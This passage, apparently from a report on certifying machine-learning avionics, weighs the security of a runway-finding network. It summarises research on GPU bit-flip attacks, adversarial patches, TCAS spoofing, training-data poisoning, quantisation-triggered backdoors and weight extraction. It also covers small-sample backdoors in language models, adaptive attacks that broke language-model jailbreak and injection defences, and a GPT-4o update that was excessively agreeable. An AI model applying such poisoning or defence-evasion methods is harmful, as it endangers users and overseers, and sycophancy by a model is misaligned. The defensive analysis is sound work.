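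A delay of this size could easily arise. One of the system's colour images, 512 pixels square, contains about 6.3 million bits before compression, so a link that carries 10 million bits a second would take 0.63 seconds to send it. Compressing the image to a twentieth of its size would cut this to about 0.03 seconds, but the developer would have to train and test the network on compressed images. A geostationary satellite link adds an unavoidable delay of 0.48 seconds, because the request and the reply each travel about 72,000 kilometres up to the satellite and back down at the speed of light.

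A late answer can still be useful. If each image is stamped with the time it was taken, software on the aircraft can use the inertial unit to work out how far the aircraft has moved since then and correct the answer. The error that remains after 0.6 seconds should be small. The correction becomes less accurate with time, however, so the designer has to choose a maximum age, after which the display discards the answer and it counts as missing.

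Cloud contracts usually state availability as a monthly percentage. A promise of 99.9 per cent permits about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month (43,200 minutes). The effect on safety depends heavily on how those minutes are spread. For example, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft might make 125,000 approaches a month and use the service for two minutes on each.

| How the 43 minutes occur | Share of approaches affected | Approaches affected in the month |
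|---|---|---|
| One continuous outage | About 1 in 1,000 | About 130, all around the same time |
| 2,592 gaps of one second, at random | About 1 in 9 | About 14,000 |

A provider could meet the same availability target with many short gaps or one long outage. Many short gaps would make the symbol flicker, which might lead crews to ignore it. One long outage would affect fewer flights but could remove the symbol from every aircraft approaching the same foggy airport.

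One outage a month is about 1.4 × 10⁻³ per hour, roughly 140 times aviation's usual limit for a major failure condition. That would rule out a function whose loss is classed as major, unless the aircraft had a local substitute. The advisory runway finder could still qualify, because a blank display counts as a nuisance.

The aircraft also needs a working radio link and identity service to use the model. If these and the model server each achieve 99.9 per cent availability and fail at different times, all three work together for about 99.7 per cent of the month, and the permitted outage rises to 130 minutes. These figures do not include deliberate jamming.

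### A model behind someone else's API

An aircraft company can train its own network and run it on rented servers, or it can pay to query a model that another company built. The delays may be the same, but a company that trains its own network has the weights and training records and can check them before upload, while one that queries another company's model may have neither. Without them, it would be hard for the company to meet EASA's request for a security assessment that includes the data sets, because it could not find out who labelled the images. CISA and its partners tell owners to ask vendors where their models are hosted and how AI is built into a product. The vendors' answers would help to trace a known problem, but they would not supply the missing training records.

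**Stolen credentials.** Each aircraft needs a secret key or token to prove that it may use the service. If the whole fleet shares one, a thief who extracts it from one discarded unit can query the model as any aircraft, and the airline can't cancel it without cutting off every aircraft. Giving each aircraft its own key, stored in protected hardware, limits the damage to one aircraft.

The provider's keys matter more. In 2023, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge access tokens and read email at about two dozen organisations, including US government departments. The CAA gives the example of an identity service that also authorises changes to a safety-related cloud service. Someone who compromised the identity service could reconfigure the cloud service, so engineers should treat such a compromise as a safety hazard as well as an information security breach.

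An attacker can train a copy of a remotely hosted model on its answers to his queries. A public API can also let him recover part of the model directly. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI language models through the public API for less than $20. That layer is a small part of each model, and the result does not carry over to a private service that returns only runway positions, but it shows that keeping the weights on a server does not keep all of them secret.

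Limits on the total number of queries would be a weak defence against copying the model. If each aircraft sends ten images a second during a two-minute approach, the fleet in the earlier example sends about 4.9 million images a day. An attacker who added 1 per cent to that would collect 49,000 answers a day, or nearly 1.5 million a month, and the operator might mistake the extra traffic for a busy weekend. A better check would compare queries with the flight schedule, because a parked aircraft does not need to locate a runway. The operator could also return only the figures that the display needs and leave out confidence scores, which make the model easier to copy.

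Cloud companies sometimes let several customers take turns on one graphics processor (GPU). Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates some rows so rapidly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row, changing bits there.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) used this to damage another user's model on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The attacker first searched his own memory for bits that would flip. He then released the piece that contained one, so that the victim's software would store model weights there, and hammered the rows beside it.

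The researchers found only eight such bits in the four memory banks they attacked, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model's accuracy. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number with five bits for the exponent. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 80 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Flips in less important bits hardly changed the results.

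Checking the file's digital signature only at loading would not reveal this attack, because the attacker changes the copy in memory afterwards. One enormous weight would probably make a runway finder produce nonsense, which the monitor or the crew should notice. The attack is therefore closer to denial of service than to faking a believable runway, although Lin and colleagues cite other work in which bit flips planted backdoors.

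The 2025 attack worked only with error-correcting code (ECC) turned off. ECC stores extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. NVIDIA recommended turning it on, and for about a year that seemed sufficient. Then *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to hammer the important rows much more often than the decoy rows that divert the chip's defences. With ECC off, this produced about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the earlier work.

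With ECC on, the researchers still caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error disables the GPU until someone resets it, and recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes. Three 20-minute recoveries would exceed the monthly downtime allowed under a 99.9 per cent availability agreement. The researchers also took full control of the host computer in an attack that lasted less than two minutes, after four days of preparation. This is more serious for the runway finder, because an intruder with that control could send any position they chose.

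Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on the GPUs they tested with high-bandwidth memory, which many data-centre processors use, or on newer GPUs with the same kind of memory as the A6000. These attacks also require running a program on the GPU, which a customer who can only submit images to an API cannot do. An airline should therefore ask which processor the service uses and who else may run code on it. It should also ask about ECC, because the provider that rented the researchers three other GPU types gave them no option to turn it on.

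A provider may replace a model without notice to improve it or save money, and the API address can stay the same. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users found that the model had become excessively agreeable. OpenAI had tested the update before release. A provider could similarly improve a vision model's average accuracy but make it worse at recognizing one kind of runway.

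An airline can check a remotely hosted model for changes by sending it the same reference images every night and comparing its answers with earlier ones. If an update changes the answer for one image in 1,000, a random set of 3,000 images has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected image. However, the test would detect the change only after the provider had made it.

### What a provider can offer

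Providers have reasonable replies to many of these objections. The simplest is *version pinning*, a promise to keep serving one fixed model until the customer agrees to change. This would let an authority approve a particular version and let the operator test a replacement before adopting it. However, a cloud company is unlikely to maintain an old model and compatible hardware for an aircraft's whole service life unless the customer pays for it under the contract.

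In a *private deployment*, the provider runs the model on machines reserved for one customer. The customer no longer shares a GPU with unknown users, and response times are easier to control, although signals still take just as long to reach a satellite. The CAA notes that private clouds offer more control over configuration and audits but cost more to maintain.

*Attestation* lets the airline check which model is running. Protected hardware in the server computes a digital fingerprint of the software, including the weights if the designer has arranged this, and signs it with a key that the server's administrators can't read. The airline compares the fingerprint with the approved one before it trusts the model's answers. This can reveal that the model has been replaced without notice, but a fingerprint taken at start-up can't reveal a bit that flips later. If the approved model was already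 poisoned, its fingerprint will still match.

Some hardware that supports attestation can also help protect a model from other customers' workloads. Lin and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential computing assigns whole GPUs to a single customer's virtual machine, which prevents the GPU sharing that their 2025 attack needed.

*Audit rights* are the only one of these offers that could give an applicant access to training records. A customer might inspect how the provider collected its images, who could change the labels, and what happened after past incidents. Large providers may offer an independent auditor's report instead of direct access. The CAA would accept this report as part of the evidence if it covers the relevant claim, and would expect compensating controls where the operator can't get enough assurance. For a safety function, those controls may include designing the aircraft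 to operate safely without the model.

### A better candidate than a runway

A remote runway finder can probably meet the CAA's test if it only advises and the aircraft removes the symbol when answers are late or implausible. It is still a poor use of remote hosting. The crew need the answer within a fraction of a second, when they may have only 16 seconds left. Even with a remote model, the aircraft would need an onboard camera, an inertial correction and a trusted monitor, and Daedalean's network already runs on board. Moving it to a server would add a radio link and a provider to the safety argument without benefiting the crew.

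Remote hosting makes more sense for a slower advisory to drone pilots. Many commercial drones fly beyond the remote pilot's visual line of sight, so the pilot depends on data. A cloud service could combine weather reports, traffic information and terrain, and advise the pilot once a minute whether the planned route is still suitable. Remote hosting helps here because much of the information is already on the ground and covers many drones at once.

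A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres during a ten-second delay, which matters little when the advice concerns several kilometres of route. The designer could let each answer stay valid for two minutes, so that one missed reply would have no effect. If replies stopped for longer, the pilot would follow a plan made before take-off, such as holding position, returning or landing. A 43-minute outage could outlast a small drone's battery, so the plan has to work even if the service does not come back.

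In the UK, CAA (2025) guidance on command links includes procedures for complete loss of the link. The CAA's *Guidance on Cyber Safety Objectives for Specific Category Operations* (2025) covers drone flights that need a risk assessment and the authority's approval. It sets safety objectives with different levels of assurance, according to sUAS News' *CAP 3098* (2025), and calls for reasonable and proportionate measures.

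The drone service would still need protection against false advice. An intruder who marked a blocked route as clear could send a drone towards a helicopter, so collision avoidance should stay on the drone, where the CAA places it. If the advice and the command link use the same mobile network, one failure would remove both. But the pilot has a minute or more to compare the advice with an airspace map, and simple software can reject any route that enters a prohibited area. A language model could summarise the weather reports for the pilot, but under the advice from CISA and its partners it should not decide whether the route is safe.

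## Does isolation keep attackers from influencing the model?

People who think the existing aircraft security rules are enough rely heavily on isolation. Others want separate evidence about the model because an attacker can, they argue, still influence it through the camera, the supply chain or the device itself. Researchers have tried attacks through all three, but seldom on anything like an aircraft, so applying their results to a runway finder takes some care.

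### Patterns in front of the camera

Nobody appears to have published a physical test of an attack on a runway detector. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists three significant challenges for such detectors: robustness to adversarial attacks, the runway's changing size in the image, and the amount of computation required. The closest physical experiments involved cars viewed from above.

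Du and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed patterns on paper and placed them on or around three real cars. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone 60 metres up. They had full access to the car detector and had designed the patterns using pictures of the street and car park where they filmed. They reported that the detector's confidence that a car was present fell by 25 to 85 per cent, depending on the car and conditions.

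Part of that drop may have come from simply covering the roof, whatever the pattern. In the team's digital tests, a patch of random noise on the roof cut the detector's confidence by 29 per cent in the street and 51 per cent in the car park, while the best of the designed patterns cut it by 71 and 88 per cent. The team didn't test random patches on the real cars, so it is unknown how much of the physical effect came from covering the roof.

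The digital tests also failed to predict which pattern would work best outdoors. Strips on the ground around a car beat the rooftop pattern in the digital tests but did worse in the street. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report the same reversal, but they reuse the 2021 physical results rather than running a second field trial. They suggest that the strips did worse because they have to stay lined up with the car as the viewpoint changes, whereas a rooftop pattern moves with the car.

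Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put more realistic limits on the attacker by restricting the pattern to colours measured from a particular printer, a size that fits on a vehicle, and detail coarse enough to show up from altitude. In simulation, they attacked a model that labels every pixel of an image. From almost directly overhead, the pattern succeeded in 69 per cent of cases at 19 to 30 metres, but in under 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. The success rate also fell as the viewing angle increased, from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

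They then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of altitudes. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures is (1 − *p*)²¹, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.133. The test therefore excludes only rates above about 13.3 per cent and can't rule out the simulated rate of 12.1 per cent. The pairs came from just seven poses, so the real bound is probably higher.

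A landing aircraft sees a flat pattern on the ground much less clearly than a drone overhead does, because on a three-degree approach its camera looks almost along the ground. If the camera's 512 pixels span 60 degrees, each pixel covers roughly 2 metres across the runway and 39 metres along it from a kilometre away. A pattern 10 metres square would then be about five pixels wide and a quarter of a pixel high. The pattern would cover more pixels at closer range, or if the network's input were cropped from a higher-resolution image, and lights and upright objects don't flatten this way. Still, painting a pattern beside a runway looks like a much less promising attack than the digital results suggest.

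These experiments also tried to keep a network from detecting something, which on the runway finder would probably only blank the display. To show a believable runway in the wrong place, an attacker would have to shift the network's output and keep it shifted as the real runway grew larger in the image. None of the physical experiments attempted anything like this.

Isolation takes one advantage away from the attacker, the ability to tailor a pattern to each image. Someone who paints the ground must use the same pattern for every approach and lighting condition, whereas an intruder who can alter images on their way to a remote server could, in principle, tailor each one. Shrestha and colleagues tested a single printable pattern digitally on 24 views, and it succeeded 42 per cent of the time. When they designed a new pattern for each view, they succeeded every time, though they regard this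 as an upper limit and not as a realistic attack.

The same applies to attacks on several sensors at once. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, simulated a drone landing on a moving vehicle. An attacker who altered the landing markers in the drone's camera images and falsified its other sensor data to match could spoil the landing without setting off its anomaly detector. If the drone's system were isolated and had its own sensors, the attacker would have to deceive each sensor physically.

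### What happened with production cars

Cars provide better evidence about finished products because researchers can rent them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. That result alone does not show that every car with a sign-reading camera was vulnerable.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for hiding signs from four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They designed the patterns on public sign-recognition models because carmakers keep their own secret. They drove on top of a parking structure at about 8 kilometres an hour towards stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public model, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded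 every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

Each combination had only three runs, and by the same formula as before, three failures rule out only success rates above 63 per cent. The 84 failed runs together are more persuasive, although all took place at low speed on sunny afternoons.

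Wang and colleagues think the failures may be partly due to how the cars store signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 30 such moments and the pattern has an independent 90 per cent chance of working at each, the chance that the sign stays hidden throughout is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. When the researchers rescored earlier attacks this way, some with claimed success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

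Memory has the opposite effect when the attacker wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. A pattern that works 10 per cent of the time would have about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 30 moments.

However, memory can't fully explain the results. The one car that didn't store signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car on which two attacks succeeded did store them. A more ordinary explanation is that a pattern designed on one network often fails on another, and the networks in production cars may differ more from the public networks than those differ from each other.

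Showing the network a false runway is more like showing a car a false sign than hiding a real one. If the software around the network kept the first runway it received, an attacker would only need to fool the network briefly. Daedalean's design smooths the network's answers over successive frames, so an attacker should have to keep fooling it. Secrecy probably protected the cars too, but an aircraft manufacturer shouldn't count on it for 30 years, because airlines sell and scrap equipment, which attackers could then obtain.

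### False aircraft on a collision-avoidance display

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has a similar weakness, although it contains no machine learning. It locates nearby aircraft from their radio replies, and nothing in a reply proves who sent it. If TCAS calculates that a collision is likely, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the crew must follow even if a controller has told them otherwise. Isolating TCAS from the aircraft's other networks would not stop an attacker from sending it false replies, because it needs the radio to detect other aircraft.

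In *On a Collision Course*, Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024) presented the first practical radio attack on TCAS. Under controlled conditions, they made false aircraft appear and triggered alerts, using equipment that cost about $10,000. CISA's January 2025 advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, describes two vulnerabilities. One lets an attacker make false aircraft appear and has no available mitigation. The other lets an attacker switch off the climb and descend instructions on aircraft with older transponders, and operators can fix it with an upgrade. CISA considered both unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory.

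Less than six weeks later, on 1 March 2025, ten aircraft near Washington's Reagan National Airport received TCAS alerts about traffic that neither the crews nor the controllers could find. The alerts continued for three hours. Eight crews reported instructions to manoeuvre, and three aircraft broke off their landings.

Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Target*, argue that the events are consistent with a deliberate attack. Aircraft from two manufacturers showed the same false target, which makes an equipment fault very unlikely, and the team produced a comparable effect inside a shielded enclosure. But according to a letter from a House of Representatives committee, the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and attributed the interference to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service was using near the approach path.

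Both accounts involve a transmitter on the ground but differ over why it was there. The committee's explanation seems safer to accept because it rests on measurements, so this was not a confirmed attack. The incident still weakens CISA's reassurance, because signals from the ground apparently caused airline crews to receive false instructions in normal service. The same transmitter could affect every equipped aircraft on the approach without anyone having physical access to them.

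Instrument landing signals are open to similar deception. In flight-simulator tests, researchers used false signals to make automatic landings touch down between 18 and more than 50 metres off target. This is a reason to use a camera-based runway finder, because a radio transmitter cannot change the camera's image. The camera gives attackers another input to target, but it also lets the crew check the landing signals.

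### Corruption before delivery

In 2017, Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University planted a backdoor in a neural network that classified traffic signs. The network read normal stop signs correctly but misread those with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake with a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, to which they had attached a yellow sticky note. Part of the backdoor survived when they retrained the network for Swedish signs, and the trigger reduced accuracy by 25 per cent on average.

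The Swedish test matters because developers of small vision models often start from weights that somebody else trained. A company could protect its runway images carefully and still inherit a backdoor from weights it downloaded for free. Those weights may have been trained on images that nobody controlled. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could have poisoned 0.01 per cent of either of two large public image collections for about $60.

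In 2022, Xingshuo Han and colleagues poisoned the training data of lane detectors so that ordinary objects such as traffic cones would trigger a false lane position, and demonstrated the effect on physical vehicles. Lane detectors output the position of lines and not just a label, so a false lane is much closer than a missed stop sign to the runway finder reporting a believable runway in the wrong place.

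In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in a language model at every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a chosen phrase. For the largest model, which had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Earlier work had often assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger data sets safer.

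The figure of 250 should not be applied directly to a runway finder, which could take fewer poisoned images to corrupt or many more, depending on which of its differences from a large language model matters most. A small vision network may train on each image dozens of times, whereas a large language model trains on most of its text about once. Making a model produce gibberish is also simpler than making it shift a runway's reported position consistently through a whole approach.

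Attackers' access to training data differs even more. Anyone can publish a web page that a language-model developer might collect, but the images for a runway finder come largely from the developer's own flights. To tamper with them, an attacker would have to recruit an employee, break into the labelling system or compromise a contractor. Controlling the data therefore gives real protection, as long as the developer also controls the starting weights.

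The finding does show that a small percentage of poisoned examples is not necessarily safe. In a set of a million runway images, 250 would be one in 4,000. Some evidence suggests that small numbers can work for images as well. In 2021, Carlini and Andreas Terzis poisoned 300 of 3 million captioned pictures and planted a backdoor in the model trained on them. A developer who wants to argue that an attack on its own network needs more poisoned examples than that would have to test it.

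### Backdoors that appear after compression

Developers often compress a model to fit it onto an embedded computer. One common method, *quantisation*, stores each weight as one of 256 levels instead of as a 32-bit number. If the levels are 0.01 apart, weights of 0.031 and 0.034 both become 0.03. Quantisation therefore removes small differences in the weights, and an attacker can use those differences to keep a backdoor inactive until someone compresses the model.

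Hua Ma and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices. Their full-precision image classifiers did not respond to the trigger, and the backdoor detectors they tried did not flag them. The trigger worked nearly every time after ordinary compression to 8 bits, even when the person compressing the model had no bad intentions and did it correctly.

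The attacker must control the model that the developer compresses, so this attack mainly concerns pre-trained weights and models from suppliers. A developer who tests only the full-precision version would be testing a different function from the one on the aircraft. Repeating the tests on the compressed file, on the actual processor, corrects that error but won't reveal a trigger that the tests don't include.

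### Hands on the box

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on equipment without an internet connection, got in with help from the people who maintained the equipment. The malware, discovered in 2010, reached the computers controlling centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, most likely on a USB drive or a contractor's laptop. It changed the centrifuges' speed while operators saw normal readings, and analysts estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Part of it carried valid digital signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

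The runway finder's signature check should be harder to defeat than any protection those controllers had. It should stop a criminal who has a laptop and a bribed technician but not the avionics company's signing key. But a state that spent years on Natanz could also spend years obtaining that key, and isolation would then delay the false file only until the next maintenance visit.

An attacker who opens the device can interfere with the stored weights directly. In 2023, Mathieu Dumont and colleagues used a laser to change the weights of a neural network on a 32-bit microcontroller, a small processor found in many embedded devices. The damage depends heavily on which bits change. Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues calculated in 2019 that 13 well-chosen changes among 93 million bits would reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 70 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while 100 random changes would reduce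 it by less than one percentage point. The second figure offers some reassurance about cosmic rays, which flip bits at random at cruising altitude. In a later simulation, Rakin's team planted a backdoor with 84 changes.

A laser is still an impractical way to attack an airliner. The attacker needs a laboratory and an exposed chip, then has to return the unit to service without anyone noticing, and the attack affects only one aircraft. GPUHammer, by contrast, required only the ability to run a program on a shared processor, which outsiders don't have on an isolated system.

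An attacker would do better to use the same laboratory to read out the model's weights. A processor's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles, and an attacker can work out those numbers from enough measurements. Lejla Batina and colleagues recovered the structure and weights of small networks from two microcontrollers in 2019. Péter Horváth and colleagues later recovered weights from networks running on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are common in robots and drones. In 2024, Ashley Kurian and colleagues recovered the layer settings of networks on a Google accelerator chip, though not the weights. Encrypting the stored file doesn't prevent these measurements, because the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them.

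An attacker who extracts a copy of the model from one discarded unit can refine a pattern against it at leisure, as Du and colleagues could with their detector. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, had to guess at the networks inside the production cars. Extraction would therefore remove part of what made those cars hard to fool.

### What isolation is worth

The table gives rough judgements of each attack on an isolated system. Only the radio costs come from reported figures.

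| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Aircraft affected | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern or light near the runway | Cheap materials, but a difficult design | Any aircraft with that model using that runway | Until someone removes it |
| False signals to a radio-based system such as TCAS | About $10,000 to $25,000 in equipment | Every equipped aircraft in range | While the transmitter is on |
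| Poisoned data or starting weights | Very low for public sources; an insider or break-in for controlled ones | The whole fleet, wherever the trigger appears | Until the developer replaces the model, and perhaps longer |
| Altered file through the maintenance port | Access to a loader, plus a stolen key or a flaw in the signature check | One, or every aircraft that a compromised loader visits | Until someone checks or replaces the file |
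| Laser on the memory chip | A laboratory and long access to the unit | One | Until someone reloads the weights or, in temporary memory, switches off the power |
| Weights read from a discarded unit | A laboratory and skilled work | None directly, but it helps with patterns against the fleet | As long as the fleet keeps those weights |

Isolation keeps out remote attackers. They can't falsify the position data the runway finder uses, alter each camera image, install a file overnight or query the working unit thousands of times. This large reduction supports the first view on the security of the file. The remaining attackers have to be near the runway, near the aircraft or somewhere in the supply chain.

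Poisoning is the strongest objection to relying on isolation, because one successful attack can reach the whole fleet. Painted patterns are less worrying than many laboratory results imply, but that judgement rests on evidence from cars and scale models and a rough calculation about viewing angles.

A flight test could replace much of this guesswork. Pilots could fly approaches past patterns designed with full access to the network, and past random patterns of the same size, while engineers measured how far each one shifted the reported runway position. If none of the designed patterns caused a dangerous error in about 300 independent approaches, they would probably succeed less than 1 per cent of the time under those conditions. The result would apply only to the patterns tested, and someone might later design a more effective one.

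Poisoning tests would cost less because they require no flights. One team could insert altered images into a copy of a real runway data set, varying the number from ten to several thousand, without telling the developers which images were altered. The developers would then train, compress and test the network as usual. The results would show how many altered images it takes to poison the kind of model that might go on an aircraft, and whether ordinary reviews catch the tampering.

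Evidence from service is harder to collect. The lack of reported attacks on avionics is only weak reassurance, because an airline that sees a wrong runway symbol once may record it as a glitch. At Washington, controllers had no technical means of telling a malfunction from deliberate interference. Longo and colleagues showed that the controllers could have used data the aircraft were already broadcasting. In simulation, their method located a transmitter with a median error of 855 metres, and for the Washington events it narrowed the likely source to about 4.3 square kilometres after two encounters. A runway finder could support similar investigations if it stored the camera frames whenever its answer disagreed with another instrument and somebody compared those frames across airlines.

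## Can resistance to attack be measured well enough to certify?

A flight test past painted patterns would show how the runway finder copes with those patterns, but an authority also has to worry about patterns that nobody has designed yet. People who want security evidence about the model itself assume that engineers can produce evidence covering these too, but those who would rather contain the model doubt it and expect any certificate of resistance to hold only until a better attacker comes along.

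Attack testing shows that particular attacks failed. Certified robustness proves that no change up to a stated size alters the model's answer, and formal verification proves a stated property for every input in a defined set. The proofs are stronger evidence than the tests, but only for the changes and inputs they cover.

### Attacks that have failed so far

Testers who have a vision model's weights can calculate how its error would change if each colour value in an image were slightly higher or lower. They nudge every value in the direction that increases the error, and repeat this many times while keeping the total change within a limit. The share of test images that the model still gets right is its *robust accuracy*.

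Researchers often report robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and frogs. A common test lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people hardly notice. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported one of the best results, a robust accuracy of about 74 per cent for a classifier that got 94 per cent of unaltered images right. After a decade of research, such changes could still fool one of the strongest models on about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

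Robust accuracy is also only an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the error calculation useless to the attacker, which stopped the standard attack but left the model's weaknesses in place. The researchers designed an attack for each of the seven, breaking six completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, although many of the developers had tried to test against attackers who adapt to the defence.

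In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same to twelve defences for language models. The defences were meant to stop users from extracting forbidden answers, or outsiders from hiding instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The team tuned its attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

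That result is weak evidence of how often an attack on a runway finder would succeed. Someone attacking a language model can type anything and try again, whereas someone painting the ground has to contend with the viewing angle, the light and the limits of paint. Several of the twelve defences were prompts or text filters, which have no counterpart in a small vision network. Vision models are easier to attack in one respect, because an attacker can change a colour value by a tiny amount and calculate which way to move it, while text changes by at least a character at a time. The finding that developers have repeatedly underestimated people who set out to break their particular defence does carry over, so an authority should give little weight to a developer's own report that no attack worked.

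One defence for vision models, *adversarial training*, has lasted. Developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. Aleksander Madry and colleagues developed the method in 2017, and stronger attacks later lowered the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model by only about three percentage points, to 44 per cent. A modest figure that holds up like this would be more useful to an authority than a claim of near-perfect resistance that fails within months.

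### Proving that small changes don't matter

A model *f* has certified robustness at an image *x* if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where *x′* is the altered image and ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change. If size means the largest change to any one colour value, then ε = 8/255 is the limit in the attack tests above. The runway finder outputs positions, which shift slightly with almost any change, so its designer would need a looser version. For example, the reported position might have to stay within 5 metres of the original.

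Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give certified figures for some of the strongest classifiers of this kind. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a verifier proved that the better of two networks would keep the correct label on 35.5 per cent of the test images. At ε = 2/255, the best figure was 66 per cent. For any one network, the true figure is at least the certified accuracy and at most the robust accuracy.

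The network with 35.5 per cent certified accuracy classified only 57 per cent of *unaltered* images correctly, because training a network to be verifiable tends to make it less accurate. This would be a bad trade-off for a landing aid, which has to work in ordinary weather on every flight and may never be attacked. The verifier was also allowed up to 1,000 seconds for each image, far longer than an approach lasts, so the manufacturer would have to certify test images in advance and then argue that the images in flight resemble them.

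Larger networks can use *randomised smoothing*. The system runs the model on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no small change to the original image can overturn it. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues tested the method on photographs from ImageNet, a much harder collection with 1,000 categories, and certified 49 per cent of them against changes of total size 0.5. Total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker who changed a single colour value by half its range would use up the whole allowance.

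A painted pattern would break that limit because it changes many neighbouring values by large amounts, while leaving the rest of the image unaltered. In 2022, Chong Xiang and colleagues addressed such attacks by covering parts of the image in turn, so that at least one covering hides the attacker's patch, and checking whether the model's answers agree. They certified 62 per cent of ImageNet photographs against any square patch that fills 2 per cent of the image, and the system still classified 84 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly.

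This is probably the most promising of these results for a runway finder, because the certificate covers an attack that someone could carry out and the method reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. It would also cover a backdoor whose trigger fits inside the patch, since the proof doesn't depend on how the weakness got into the model. But the method is designed for choosing labels, so someone would have to adapt it to estimate positions. The proof also assumes a single patch, so it might not cover a row of lights along the ground.

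### The collision-avoidance networks

Formal verification works best when engineers can say in physical terms what the model must do. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers worked out the right advice for each situation in advance and stored it in lookup tables of about 2 gigabytes. They later trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the tables in less than 3 megabytes.

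Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. One is that the network should never answer "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Far too many combinations of distance, angle and speed fit that description to test one by one, so the team built a program that could analyse all of them together.

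Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output then lies between 0.5 and 1.1. A verifier carries ranges like this through the network, layer by layer, to the final scores. If the best possible score for "clear of conflict" in the region is worse than the worst possible score for some other piece of advice, the property holds for every input in that region.

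The ranges tend to be too wide. For example, the true value of *a* − *a* is zero, but a method that treats the two terms as independent gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. After several layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything. The verifier then splits the problem into smaller cases, such as a particular neuron being on or off, and tries again. It stops when it finds a proof or an input that breaks the property (a *counterexample*), or when it runs out of time.

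The early proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about these networks. Three of the 13 tools answered all 186 questions, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The table shows the best tool's results on these and some larger networks.

| Network | Weights | Questions | Best tool's result |
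|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | 186 | 139 proved, 47 disproved |
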